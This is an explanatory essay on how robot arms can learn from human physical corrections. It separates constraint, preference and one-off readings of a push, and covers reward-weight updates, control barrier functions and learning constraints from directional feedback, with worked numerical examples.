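# Telling constraint corrections from preference corrections when people push robots

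## The three things a push can mean

Research on physical human–robot interaction, in which people and robots work close enough to touch, has long studied how a robot arm should react when somebody pushes it, and more recently what the arm should learn from the push. A physical correction is a push, pull, twist or takeover by a person that changes what the arm is doing. The arm's sensors measure the force and where and when it was applied, but not the reason for it.

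Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full mug of coffee past an open laptop to a table. As the mug nears the keyboard, a woman sitting there pushes the arm away from the laptop with her palm. She could have meant that the arm must never pass over the laptop, or that she would prefer it to take a wider path. Or she could have been reaching for a pen and pushed the arm only because her hand happened to be there.

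Each of these is a reading of the push, that is, a hypothesis the robot can hold about what she meant. If the push was a constraint correction, it marks a limit that the robot must respect whatever else it gives up. If it was a preference correction, it shows what she would rather have, and the robot may trade that against other aims, such as speed. If it was a one-off correction, it answered a passing event and should not change what the robot does later. The readings come apart in what the robot ought to do afterwards:

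| Reading | Same job tomorrow | Same job in a hurry | Another room, another laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint correction | Goes round the laptop | Goes round and arrives late; stops if there is no way round | Goes round that laptop too |
| Preference correction | Goes wide | Crosses the laptop if the time saved is worth more than the liking | Leans towards going wide, unless something there matters more |
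| One-off correction | Takes the original path | Takes the original path | Takes the original path |

The robot's next run won't reveal whether it took the push as a constraint or a preference, because either way it carries the mug the long way round. If it has mistaken a constraint for a preference, it will behave correctly until somebody is in a hurry and it takes the shorter route to save time.

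"One-off correction" is a convenient label, not a standard term. The woman pushed on purpose, not by accident, and the arm was right to give way, but the push gives it no reason to move differently in the future.

### Weights, penalties and limits

Most robots that learn from people store what they learn in a reward function, a formula that scores possible motions so the robot can pick the highest-scoring one. The formula is usually a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a motion such as the tilt of the mug, its height or its distance from the laptop. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), a plain-language account by the researchers behind one such method, gives the example of an arm that should move close to the table while staying far from people. A cost function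 is a reward function with the sign reversed, so lower scores are better.

An invented example shows how a weighted sum handles the laptop. The direct route takes 4 seconds, one of them above the laptop, and the wide route takes 6 seconds and never crosses it. If each second of travel adds a penalty of 1 point and each second above the laptop adds 3, the direct route totals 7 and the wide route 6, so the robot takes the wide route. If someone is in a hurry and the travel penalty rises to 2 points per second, the direct route totals 11 and the wide route 12, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop.

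The charge of 3 points is a penalty, meaning the robot will break the rule whenever doing so gains it more than 3 points. A larger charge is still a penalty. At 300 points, the arm goes wide until each second of travel loses it more than 150 points, and then it crosses. That may be good enough for every situation the robot ever meets, and engineers often rely on this.

Under a constraint, the robot instead rules out every route that passes above the laptop, then compares the scores of the rest. If only one route is left, the robot takes it, however heavily the score penalizes each extra second. If none is left, the robot has to stop. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call the permitted states the constraint set and all other states the failure set. They distinguish the constraint set from the safe set, which contains only the states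 from which the robot can stay within the limits. A mug that is 2 cm short of the laptop but moving too fast to stop in time is inside the constraint set but outside the safe set.

Engineers commonly enforce a constraint by adding a safety filter, a layer beneath the robot's ordinary controller that changes any command that would break a stated limit. Wang and colleagues describe it as having three parts: a monitor that checks each proposed command, a fallback policy that can always keep the robot safe, and a rule for stepping in when a command fails the check. The filter can sit beneath any controller, including a policy whose learned weights are all wrong.

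Many filters use a control barrier function, a function of the robot's state, usually written h, that is zero or more where the state is safe and negative where it is not. For the mug, h could be the horizontal distance to the edge of the zone above the laptop, counted as negative inside the zone. The filter keeps h from dropping below zero by limiting how fast it may fall. In *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the rate of change of h must be at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. If α(h) is h per second, a mug 40 cm from the zone may approach at up to 40 cm per second, and a mug 5 cm away at up to 5 cm per second. At the edge it may not approach at all. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's original command, so it usually changes nothing when the mug is far from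 the laptop. For h to be valid, there must always be a command within the actuation limits that meets the condition, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states.

None of these methods finds the limit, so somebody has to supply h. Wang and colleagues describe the constraint set as what "the designer wants the system to satisfy", but the woman at the table is not the designer.

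### What arms did before they learned from contact

For decades the standard answer to a push was impedance control, which Neville Hogan proposed in 1985. The arm follows a planned path as if a spring and a damper joined it to the path. In the simplified version that Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, ran on a real arm, the motor command at each moment is

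u = B(q̇ᵣ − q̇) + K(qᵣ − q)

where q is the position of the joints, qᵣ the position that the plan calls for, and the dotted symbols are the matching speeds. K is the stiffness of the spring and B the strength of the damper. When the woman pushes the arm outwards, the gap between qᵣ and q grows, and so does the pull back towards the plan. A low K makes the arm feel soft. The moment she lets go, the spring closes the gap, and if the mug has not yet passed the laptop it swings back towards it.

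Engineers have also tried making the arm stop on contact, go limp, move with the force or slow down. Each of these reactions can keep the person safe, but the arm then returns to its original plan, so in effect it treats every push as a one-off correction.

Losey and colleagues make the same point using probabilities. Their robot keeps a probability distribution over the weights the person might have in mind, and updates it according to how likely the observed push would be under each set of weights. They note that if the robot treated pushes as random disturbances, any given push would be equally likely under every set of weights. Neither the distribution nor the plan would then change, and their method would reduce to impedance control.

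People do not like working with an arm that springs back to its planned path when the plan is wrong. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, the first version of the same work, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) had ten people correct an arm carrying a cup, once with impedance control alone and once with a method that learned from the pushes. Participants rated how well the arm understood what they wanted on a seven-point scale, giving the spring-like arm 1.70 and the learning arm 5.10. They also had to push the spring-like arm harder and for longer. This result was almost inevitable, because the arm began every task with a plan that participants had been told to correct. If they had instead been pushing it away from someone's hand reaching for a pen, returning to the old path would have been the right response.

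### A spill and a liking in one reward function

The case for learning from pushes rests on the claim that people mostly push a robot on purpose, because they think it is doing something wrong. Dylan Losey, Andrea Bajcsy, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan, who wrote both papers, built an algorithm on that claim. Their 2021 paper describes a robot arm bringing a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table and gives two reasons why a person nearby might intervene. The arm may be doing the task incorrectly, for instance by tilting the mug so far that the coffee will spill. Or it may be doing the task in a way this person doesn't like, for instance by carrying the mug too high above the table.

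So the distinction between a failure and a matter of taste is there in the text. It does not survive into the mathematics. Losey and colleagues give the robot a single reward function,

r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

where φ is the list of features, θ the list of weights, u the person's push and λ a fixed positive number. The last term charges for the effort the person has to spend. Keeping the coffee upright and staying close to the table both go into φ, each with its own weight in θ. In their second user study the two sat side by side in a function of just three features: the length of the path, the height above the table and the orientation of the cup. A push shifts the weights according to how it changed the features, and nothing in that update can mark a weight as one the robot may not trade away. Spilled coffee gets a price, as height does.

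The formula also leaves out the one-off reading. Losey and colleagues accept that what a person wants can differ from one day to the next, but they hold θ constant within a task. They also accept that people push clumsily and may tilt the cup while trying to lower it, so one version of their method updates only the feature that changed most. That version still assumes the person was trying to teach the robot something about the task.

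This approach has a reasonable defence, because the work was about getting through the current task. In the first study that was a 15-second trajectory, and in 15 seconds a robot seldom has to choose between a spill and anything else of value. Bajcsy and colleagues explicitly leave open how and when to carry a learned objective over to new tasks. For one run, then, a penalty and a limit have much the same effect. Problems start when the weights are reused in later runs, which is part of the attraction of learning a reward function. Losey and colleagues point out that an arm corrected towards one table will move closer to a second table as well.

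The same researchers classify their own examples inconsistently, which shows how hard the line is to draw. In the 2021 paper's running example, carrying a mug too high is a matter of personal preference, but in its user study, the arm that carries the cup too high is "risking breaking that cup if it were to slip". The 2017 paper opens with the breakage story, then says a few paragraphs later that the robot should change its objective to reflect "this preference". In each case, a person presses the arm down by hand. The studies could not settle whether participants were expressing a preference or preventing breakage, because the experimenters chose the "true" objective and showed it to them before each task.

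Avoiding the laptop can also be either a preference or a constraint. In one simulation, Losey and colleagues model a person who "would prefer" that the arm not carry coffee over the laptop, and they give that preference a weight. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same scene, with a cup of water and a laptop, but forbids the space above the laptop with a control barrier function. When people remotely steered an arm holding a cup of water over a table with a laptop and books on it, the arm violated some constraint 59 per cent of the time with no filter and 42 per cent of the time with a filter that handled only collisions and joint limits. With the full filter, it violated none, in this scene or any other they tested.

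Yet the same filter treats tilting the cup as a penalty. Brunke and colleagues list "keep the cup of water upright" among their safety constraints, but they soften it into a weighted term because, with too many hard conditions, there may be no command that satisfies all of them. The reason is computational and doesn't reflect how much a spill matters. The softened term cut the gripper's median rotation speed by about three quarters compared with carrying a dry sponge, but it did not forbid tilting. Losey and colleagues treated a spill as a plain case of a task done wrong and keeping away from the laptop as a preference, whereas this filter penalizes tilting and makes the laptop a hard constraint. Builders of such robots would do well to record what a correction meant separately from how the controller enforces it, because otherwise the meaning will be lost the first time someone retunes the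 filter.

### When designers know the limits already

Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, argue that a single reward function mixes up behaviour the task requires with behaviour a person would merely like. They separate the two using a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of high-level actions such as "grab this" or "move that there". Hard constraints are goals the planner has to reach. Preferences are soft constraints, which in the definition they adopt are conditions the user would like met but will accept going unmet because of the cost or a conflict with something else. In their kitchen example, passing the ingredients the recipe needs is a hard constraint, and how often the robot opens the cupboards is a soft one.

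That is the clearest statement of the difference in this literature, and it matches the hurry column of the table above almost exactly. But Narcomey and colleagues learn only the preferences. They assume the robot already has the hard constraints, because in many settings designers know them and they stay fixed, while preferences vary from user to user and over time.

The remaining problem is still difficult. Their system learns from simulated users' choices between pairs of robot motions, with no pushing. It has to identify three preferences: how the cupboards should end up, how many of them the robot operates, and the order of the jobs. After ten choices by a simulated user who made no errors, their best model got all three right 72 per cent of the time. When the simulated users chose with a level of noise that Narcomey and colleagues call typical, no model got all three right more than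 22 per cent of the time. The problem is hard partly because one choice can have several explanations. If the user picks the motion in which the robot both closes the cupboards and serves the snacks before the plates, the system can't tell from that choice which of the two she cared about. A push that moves the mug away from the laptop and also nearer the table edge is ambiguous in the same way.

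The assumption about designers is right for some limits, even at home. The manufacturer knows how far the joints can turn and that the arm should not hit the wall or itself, and no robot should need a push to learn these limits. The limit involving the laptop is harder to set in advance. Brunke and colleagues observe that existing filters take their constraints as given. The constraints that matter in a kitchen depend on the objects and the scene, and writing them out by hand is tedious. For example, the same arm may carry a dry sponge over the same laptop without anyone objecting. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that run on models combining vision, language and movement, attributes household hazards less to the tasks themselves than to the homes, which are unstructured and full of people.

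Brunke and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, propose the limits. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, with one query per object and relation, it found 99 per cent of the correct ones, but only 60 per cent of its proposals were correct. With a single query for the whole list, the figures were 78 and 29 per cent. A newer model would probably do better. Surplus limits can cause problems, though. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) includes simulated caregiving tasks in which a baseline system called SemanticSafe invented constraints between objects, often stopped at barriers that did not exist, and took no account of where the person was.

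Better models also won't supply facts that are missing from the picture. The laptop may be dead and waiting to be recycled, or it may hold the only copy of a thesis. The woman at the table knows which, but the designer doesn't. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), the plan for a study in which people with no background in robotics teach an arm household tasks over three visits, relies on similar reasoning, though about skills more than limits. Training a robot in advance for every home would be expensive and would expose private information, so some of the teaching has to happen where the robot lives. If some of the limits also have to be taught there, they will sometimes come as a push on the arm, and the force sensor won't distinguish that push from one that expresses a preference or one made while reaching for a pen.

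## Updating the robot's preferences from a push

A force sensor measures a push in newtons, but the robot's preferences are represented by weights in a reward function. Between 2017 and 2021, Losey and colleagues worked out how to use the push to update those weights while the robot is still doing the task. Much of the later work on corrections builds on their method or uses it as a baseline.

### From force to path to weights

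The robot can't directly observe the weights θ, which represent the preferences of the woman at the table. Losey and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here θ is hidden, and each push is an observation about it. They assume that a person pushes, with some error, in a direction that raises the score under her own weights, while limiting her effort. The effort penalty in the reward function, λ‖u‖², also discourages plans that rely on her to do the robot's work.

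Solving that model exactly means keeping a probability for every possible set of weights and planning around every push that might come later, which is far too slow for a seven-jointed arm that has to respond while someone is holding it. Losey and colleagues therefore simplified the model. Their robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights, plans as though that estimate were right, and compares whole paths instead of individual motor commands. They tested it in a flat simulated world with a simulated person who behaved as the model assumes. Normalized regret, which measures the score the robot loses by not moving exactly as the person wanted, was 0.62 for the simplified version and 0.55 for a fuller version that kept probabilities over two possible weights. The loss in performance is small, but a robot with only one estimate cannot keep track of two possible explanations for a push.

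While the person is pushing, the robot repeats three calculations. It first turns the force into a path:

ξₕ = ξᵣ + μA⁻¹U

Here ξᵣ is the planned path, a list of waypoints. U is a list of the same length that holds the force at the present moment and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A ties each waypoint to its neighbours, so the push bends the path smoothly between a fixed start and a fixed end instead of moving one waypoint and leaving a spike. The woman touched the arm at one point along the path, so most of ξₕ is a guess at the path she would have drawn.

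Next the robot adds up each feature along both paths, which gives two lists of totals, Φ(ξₕ) and Φ(ξᵣ). Finally it moves the weights by the difference:

new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ))

The update raises the weight of each feature that is higher on the bent path than on the planned one and lowers the weight of each feature that is lower. The number α sets the step size.

The update comes from choosing the weights θ that maximize θ·(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)) − ‖θ − old θ‖²/2α. The first term is how much better the bent path ξₕ scores than the planned path ξᵣ, and the second penalizes moving away from the old weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives the update. The penalty on the person's effort drops out because it does not depend on θ, so pushing harder has more effect only by bending the path further. Pushing for longer also has more effect, because the robot applies the update at every time step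 of contact.

The robot then plans the best path for the new weights and follows it with the usual spring-and-damper control. It replans from the original starting point. If it replanned from wherever her hand had moved the arm, the arm would never resist her, and she could not feel whether its plan had changed.

Losey and colleagues note that the arithmetic matches earlier rules for robots that learn from corrected or demonstrated paths. Their contribution was to derive it from physical contact and use it during a run. In *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) considered the approach practical only for simple tasks with a few features, because replanning in more complex settings took at least a second. Their alternative skips the reward function and adjusts the path's parameters directly, in under a millisecond. When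 those parameters are waypoints, though, the robot learns a better path but not what was wrong with the old one, so it can't apply the correction to another laptop.

### One push, with numbers

Suppose the arm with the mug has two features whose weights it can learn: clearance from the laptop and uprightness of the mug. Each total runs from 0 to 1. At the start the arm gives clearance no weight at all and uprightness a weight of 0.5. The woman pushes the arm away from the laptop, and because her palm lands to one side of the gripper, the mug tips a little. With α set to 0.5, a single update goes like this:

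| | Clearance from laptop | Uprightness of mug |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total on the planned path | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total on the bent path | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Difference | +0.4 | −0.15 |
| New weight | 0.2 | 0.425 |

Suppose the arm can take either a direct path or a wide one. The wide path keeps the mug just as upright and has a clearance of 0.9 instead of 0.3, but the reward function subtracts 0.1 for its extra length. Before the push, the extra clearance added nothing to the reward, so the arm took the direct path. After the push, it adds 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 penalty, so the arm takes the wide path.

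That is what she wanted, but the weight on uprightness also dropped from 0.5 to 0.425, so the arm now gives slightly less priority to not spilling coffee.

### Unintended learning

Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. It is hard to avoid on an arm with many joints, because pushing the gripper sideways usually turns it as well. They simulated a person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table but tended to also pull it towards her body. When the robot updated every weight from every push, it first learned that closeness to the person mattered, and she had to correct it again to undo that. She corrected the robot during 5.24 time steps on average.

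They addressed this by letting each push change only one weight. In principle, the robot should work out which weight the person wanted to change by predicting how the features would shift if each weight in turn were different, then picking the prediction that best matches the push. That takes too long to compute in real time, so they update only the weight of the feature that changed most. This requires all the features to be on a common scale. With the one-feature rule, the same simulated person needed 3.56 time steps of correction instead of 5.24. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the two rules behaved identically.

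In the mug example the rule works well. Clearance changed by 0.4 and uprightness by only 0.15, so the weight on clearance rises to 0.2 as before and the weight on uprightness stays at 0.5. But the rule relies on the largest change being the one she intended. If she had tipped the mug further while pushing it away from her laptop, so that uprightness fell by 0.45, the rule would have cut the weight on uprightness to 0.275, making spills more likely, and left the weight on clearance at zero.

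### Two studies on the JACO2 arm

Losey and colleagues tested the method on people with a JACO2, a seven-jointed arm made by Kinova. The first study was the ten-person comparison with impedance control, in which people pushed the learning arm less and felt that it understood them better. Participants corrected the arm when it tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop, doing each task twice with each controller. Only one of the arm's weights was wrong in each task, so unintended learning could not occur. The learning arm also came closer to the intended behaviour (p < 0.0001), and participants rated it 4.80 out of 7 for collaboration, against 1.80 for the arm under impedance control.

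The participants did not find the learning arm significantly more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it would "seem to fall into another mode". This fits an arm that has just replanned its whole path around new weights, and suggests people could see that the arm had learned something without being sure what. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and none was older than 34.

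The second study compared the one-feature rule with updating everything at once. Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, used both rules on two tasks. In one task only the height of the cup was wrong, and in the other both its height and its angle were. When both were wrong, the one-feature rule finished with weights closer to the intended ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, the results were mixed. With the one-feature rule, the arm did better on the cup's angle, which was already right, but worse on its height (p < 0.001), the only thing that needed fixing. This is likely because some pushes meant to lower the cup tilted it more than they lowered it, so the rule treated them as corrections to the angle.

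In both tasks the one-feature rule moved weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt less need to undo what the arm had learned. But they pushed about as hard and as long with either rule, and overall the arm's actual motion was no closer to the ideal. The gain was in the final weights, which matter most if someone reuses them. The rule may help less in a kitchen, because the experimenters told participants which rule the arm was using and how it worked, so they could adapt their pushes. A visitor reaching past the arm wouldn't know to do that.

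### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Picking the feature that changed most doesn't help explain a push when two features that could explain it change together. If a cup that the robot doesn't need to avoid stands beside the laptop, dragging the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) make this point in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* using the usual laptop example, where the drag also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture.

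Their solution is to have the person correct the scene instead of the robot's motion. In extended reality, where a virtual robot can pass over a virtual laptop without damage, the robot's motion replays unchanged while the person moves the objects until the motion is acceptable. The path and posture stay the same, so the correction must be about the object that moved.

Ngui and colleagues built this on feature traces, a technique from 2021 in which a person moves the arm from a place where some quality is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from above the laptop outwards. A neural network learns the feature from several such movements. The new version also accepts traces in which the object moves and the arm's path does not change. They tested it with a laptop and a harmless cup next to each other. From traces of a moving arm, none of their models learned that the laptop was the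 relevant object, and all penalized the area around both objects. When the laptop moved instead, the model that receives hand-built measurements of the gripper's position relative to each object came close to the right answer. Two others, which have to work out such relations themselves, penalized too wide an area.

This is good evidence that moving an object can give the robot information that moving its arm does not. It is not yet evidence about people, because Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and left the study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene for future work. The method also wouldn't help much with a push that has already happened, unless somebody stops to replay it.

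*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addressed the related problem of features that stop working when the surroundings change. The robot uses corrections made near a laptop to infer which of its learned features depend on the laptop, then adjusts those features to the new setting.

### Pushes that only make sense together

The update rule treats each push as separate evidence. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) showed how this can go wrong in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. In their example, two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries between them towards the wrong container, and a person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm the right way but squeezes or stretches the bag. The second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. Taken alone, the first push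 is evidence that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

Li and colleagues score the whole series of K pushes at once:

D = Σ ρᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₕᵗ, θ) − γ Σ ‖uᵗ‖²

The first sum adds up the reward R of the path after each push, with the factor ρ making earlier pushes count for less. The second adds up the effort of all the pushes, and γ sets how much effort counts. Li and colleagues then compare D with the highest value that any series of K pushes could have reached under the same weights. The closer the person came to that maximum, the more probable the weights. If the shape of the bag didn't matter to her, the push that restored it was wasted effort, so that push makes weights that ignore the shape less likely. Finding the maximum is slow because it involves choosing both when and how to push, so they compute it beforehand for a set of candidate weights, and the robot looks it up during the task.

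Nine people each corrected a pair of Franka Panda arms over five rounds, and the robot had to choose the right set of weights from three candidates. It chose correctly 82 per cent of the time using the sequence of pushes, 53 per cent using only the final path, and 31 per cent, about chance, when it treated the pushes as independent. In a browser version with 15 people and a single simulated robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence. The sequence was more informative only when there were two robots to correct.

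So the benefit comes when a person cannot fix everything in one movement. That can happen with a single arm too, if she pushes the mug away from the laptop and then twists it back upright. However, the test was lenient, because the right weights were always among the three options.

If a person's push briefly crosses a limit, that is only weak evidence that she has no such limit. Li and colleagues justify counting the intermediate paths by saying that nobody would crush the bag just to save herself a correction, which sounds like a constraint. Yet even the best possible corrections in their task squeezed or stretched the bag slightly, because there was no other way to get it to the right place.

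### Corrections as rankings

Weighted sums need somebody to list the features beforehand. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, did without the list. They trained a small neural network to give each state of the robot a score, and they turned each correction into a set of rankings. The stretch of path the person imposed ranks above the stretch the robot had planned, and also above slightly altered copies of the imposed stretch. The network's scores R fix how likely each ranking is:

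P(ξₕ ranks above ξᵣ) = exp R(ξₕ) / (exp R(ξₕ) + exp R(ξᵣ))

If the two stretches score the same, the imposed one has a 50 per cent probability of ranking higher. The probability is 73 per cent if it scores one point more, and 95 per cent if it scores three points more. Training adjusts the network until the rankings in its training data become likely. Full demonstrations and side-by-side choices between motions can also be turned into rankings, so the same network can learn from all of them.

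The advantage showed when features were missing. Mehta and Losey had simulated people teach a real arm to stay close to a table, to avoid a laptop or to keep a cup upright, with 20 inputs each. When the robot had all the right features, the older feature-based methods did as well as the network or better. When it had only the distance to the goal, the network made fewer errors on the laptop and cup tasks. One of the older methods went on crediting every correction to the only feature it had. (A robot can guard against this by estimating its situational confidence, meaning how well its features explain a given push.)

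In a study with 15 people, five per task, the network also did better than most of the alternatives. But it received two demonstrations, two corrections and two side-by-side choices from each person, so the study doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

Rankings are poorly suited to telling a constraint from a preference because they record which path is better but not by how much. A woman who would never allow coffee over her laptop and a woman who would mildly prefer it elsewhere give the same ranking. Ranking the imposed path above its altered copies adds a second problem. If the push marked a limit, a path 5 cm further out would be just as acceptable, but the training data ranks it lower. The robot therefore learns to favour the particular path the person happened to push it along, instead of learning which paths are allowed and which are forbidden.

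A robot can fit past corrections well and still be wrong about the reason for them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes rewards learned from ranked pairs that predict unseen rankings almost perfectly, but do so using features that are only correlated with the ones that matter. The error appears when a robot optimizes the reward and reaches situations where that correlation no longer holds.

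Later work has moved away from explicit reward functions. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses rankings to train a policy, a rule from situations to actions, directly. A supervisor watches an on-screen forecast of the next second of motion and takes over with a gamepad or keyboard if the forecast looks bad. The learner records that her action was better than its own, both in the present state and in the next few states it was about to reach. If the record covers too few states, the same mistake comes back a moment later, but if it covers too many, the learner applies her steering in places where she would have steered differently. In a driving simulator with steps of a tenth of a second, four steps worked best. With a human supervisor, the policy succeeded in 76 per cent of test drives after 10,000 training steps, of which she had supplied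 2,900. The best competing method reached 46 per cent.

All of this took place in simulation, and no one touched a robot. Supervisors took over largely to stop the car from crashing or leaving the road, but Cai and colleagues store those takeovers in the same form as a preference for smoother steering, which shows how broadly the word "preference" is now used.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses the person's corrections for a narrower purpose. A robot that already has a working policy learns from them which combinations of joint movements corrections tend to involve, and how large the corrections are. It then learns by trial, from the task reward, which adjustments to make within that range, rather than copying the person's movements. From a push away from the laptop, such a robot would learn in what directions and how far it may adjust its motion, but it would go round the laptop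 only if doing so increased the task reward.

### Everything has a price

If the woman means that coffee must never pass over her laptop, the robot can only store that as a large weight on clearance, which is still a penalty. The network that Mehta and Losey trained can't make the penalty large, because it scores every state between −1 and +1. A moment above the laptop can score at most 2 points lower than a moment anywhere else, so many small gains along the rest of the path can outweigh it.

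The experiments don't expose this problem because nobody in them was trying to teach the robot that something must never happen, whatever the benefit. The simulated people whom Losey and colleagues used had true weights such as 1 or 0.5, and the objectives that real participants had to teach took the same form. A robot that stored a limit as a weight therefore could not have scored worse for it.

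Pushing is also a poor way to build up a large weight. In the worked example, the arm takes the wide path once the weight on clearance passes 0.167, because the extra clearance then outweighs the 0.1 penalty for extra length. One push raised the weight to 0.2. The arm then does what the woman wanted, so she stops pushing and the weight stays at 0.2, whether she mildly disliked the old path or would never have allowed it. If somebody in a hurry later raises the penalty on path length by a quarter, the wide path's extra length adds a penalty of 0.125 while its extra clearance is worth only 0.12, so the arm carries the coffee over the laptop again.

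## Updating the robot's limits from a push

Losey and colleagues, and most of those who built on their work, use a push to update the robot's objective, whereas *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to update what the robot is allowed to do. The robot already knows its task, and each correction narrows down a limit on how it may do it. The paper presents this as the first method to learn safety constraints from human feedback. That claim is slightly overstated, since one of its baselines comes from earlier work on learning constraints from a person's stop signals. But the robot does update its limit while it is still moving.

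### A known task and an unknown limit

The robot uses model predictive control, the MPC of the title. It works out the best motion for the next short stretch of time, carries out the first step, and plans again from wherever it has got to. The best motion ξ is the one that

minimizes J(ξ) subject to g(ξ) ≤ 0

J is the cost of the task, such as the distance still to travel and the effort of moving, and the designer writes it in advance. The function g marks the limit. It is negative while the motion stays within the limit, zero at the edge and positive beyond it, which is the opposite sign convention to a control barrier function. Xie and colleagues build g from features:

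g = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + … + θᵣφᵣ

The first feature, φ₀, always has a weight of 1, because otherwise doubling every weight would leave the limit unchanged. The robot has to learn the other weights, θ. Unlike reward weights, these only set where the boundary lies and add nothing to the score.

In practice the robot solves a smoothed version of the problem, minimizing

B = J − γ ln(−g)

Here −g is the margin, or how far the motion is inside the limit. As the margin shrinks to zero, the logarithmic term grows without bound. Xie and colleagues call this term a penalty, but no reduction in J is large enough to justify crossing the limit. γ sets how far the robot stays from the limit, and as γ shrinks towards zero, the plan approaches the solution of the original problem.

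In an invented version of the mug example, the only unknown is d, the smallest clearance from the laptop, in centimetres, that the woman at the table will accept. If the plan passes the laptop at a clearance of x, then g = d − x and the margin is x − d. Each extra centimetre of clearance lengthens the path and adds 0.5 to J, and γ is 1. The robot initially has only the range 0 to 16 for d, so it uses 8 as its estimate. It then minimizes 0.5x − ln(x − 8), which gives x = 10. The planned clearance is therefore 10 cm, 2 cm outside the estimated limit.

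### What one push rules out

The woman pushes the arm outwards. Xie and colleagues assume that a push points, on average, in a direction that lowers B as it would be under the person's own limit. If a is the direction of the push, then

⟨a, −∇J⟩ + (γ / −g) ⟨a, −∇g⟩ ≥ 0

The first term measures how much the push helps the task, and the second how much it helps safety. The factor γ/−g comes from differentiating the logarithm, since the slope of ln(m) is 1/m. One equation in the paper omits the γ, but the proof in the appendix includes it. The margin is in the denominator, so the same movement away from the limit counts for more when the margin is small. In the mug example, a centimetre of extra clearance adds 0.25 to the second term when the margin is 4 cm, 0.5 when it is 2 cm and 2 when it is half a centimetre.

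This lets the robot work backwards from the push to the limit. Pushing the arm outwards loses 0.5 per centimetre on the task, so it makes sense only if it gains at least that much in safety. That requires a margin of 2 cm or less from the woman's own limit, so d must be at least 8. Xie and colleagues also assume that people push while the robot is still within the limit, so d must be less than 10. This one push narrows the range for d from 0–16 to 8–10. The robot's next guess is 9, and it will pass the laptop at 11 cm.

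How hard she pushed doesn't matter, unlike in Losey and colleagues' method, because multiplying *a* by any positive number leaves the inequality unchanged. Xie and colleagues wanted this because, when force counts, a person who pushes too hard can make the robot overshoot. When only direction counts, half of all possible pushes are consistent with any given limit, so the person does not have to be precise.

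With more than one unknown, each push makes two flat cuts through the hypothesis space, the set of values that θ could still have. One cut removes the values under which the push would have made things worse, and the other removes those under which the plan had already crossed the limit. The remaining set is always convex, with flat sides.

The first of these cuts always passes through the robot's current guess. The plan was already the best one under that guess, so the gradient of B is zero there and no push could have improved on it. In the mug example, the cut fell at exactly 8. If the guess is near the edge of the remaining space, the cut might remove very little, whereas a cut through a guess near the middle removes a large part whichever way the person pushes. Finding the exact centre of mass takes too much computation, so Xie and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that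 fits inside the remaining space, which a computer can find quickly. By an older theorem about such ellipsoids, each push then removes at least 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of unknowns.

### How many pushes it takes

That guarantee leads to an upper bound on the number of corrections:

K = ⌈ ln(τᵣρʳ / V) / ln(1 − 1/r) ⌉

V is the volume of the starting box, the range of values the designer allows for θ. ρ is the radius of a ball that fits inside the small region of θ values the person would be content with. τᵣ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. The brackets mean rounding up.

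With two unknowns, a box of side 10 has an area of 100, and a ball of radius 0.5 is a disc with an area of 0.785. Each push cuts away at least half of what is left of the box, so a seventh cut would leave an area of at most 100/2^7 = 0.781, which is less than the disc's. If the assumptions hold, no cut can remove any part of the disc, so the robot must have made a guess inside it by then. The formula gives 6.99, which rounds up to 7.

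In tests with simulated people, who obeyed the assumptions by design, the robot needed fewer corrections than the upper bound. In one test, it had to learn a limit on the angle and speed of a pendulum, with two unknowns, a box of side 8 and a radius of 0.02. It needed 11.76 corrections on average over 50 runs. Xie and colleagues give the bound for this case as 17.28, but they leave out the factor of π in the area of a disc. Including π gives 15.6, or 16 after rounding up. A baseline that used the size of the push as well as its direction needed 240 corrections on average. In a second test, with five unknowns, a simulated two-jointed arm learned the shape of a narrow corridor in 25 to 30 corrections, compared with a bound of 69.

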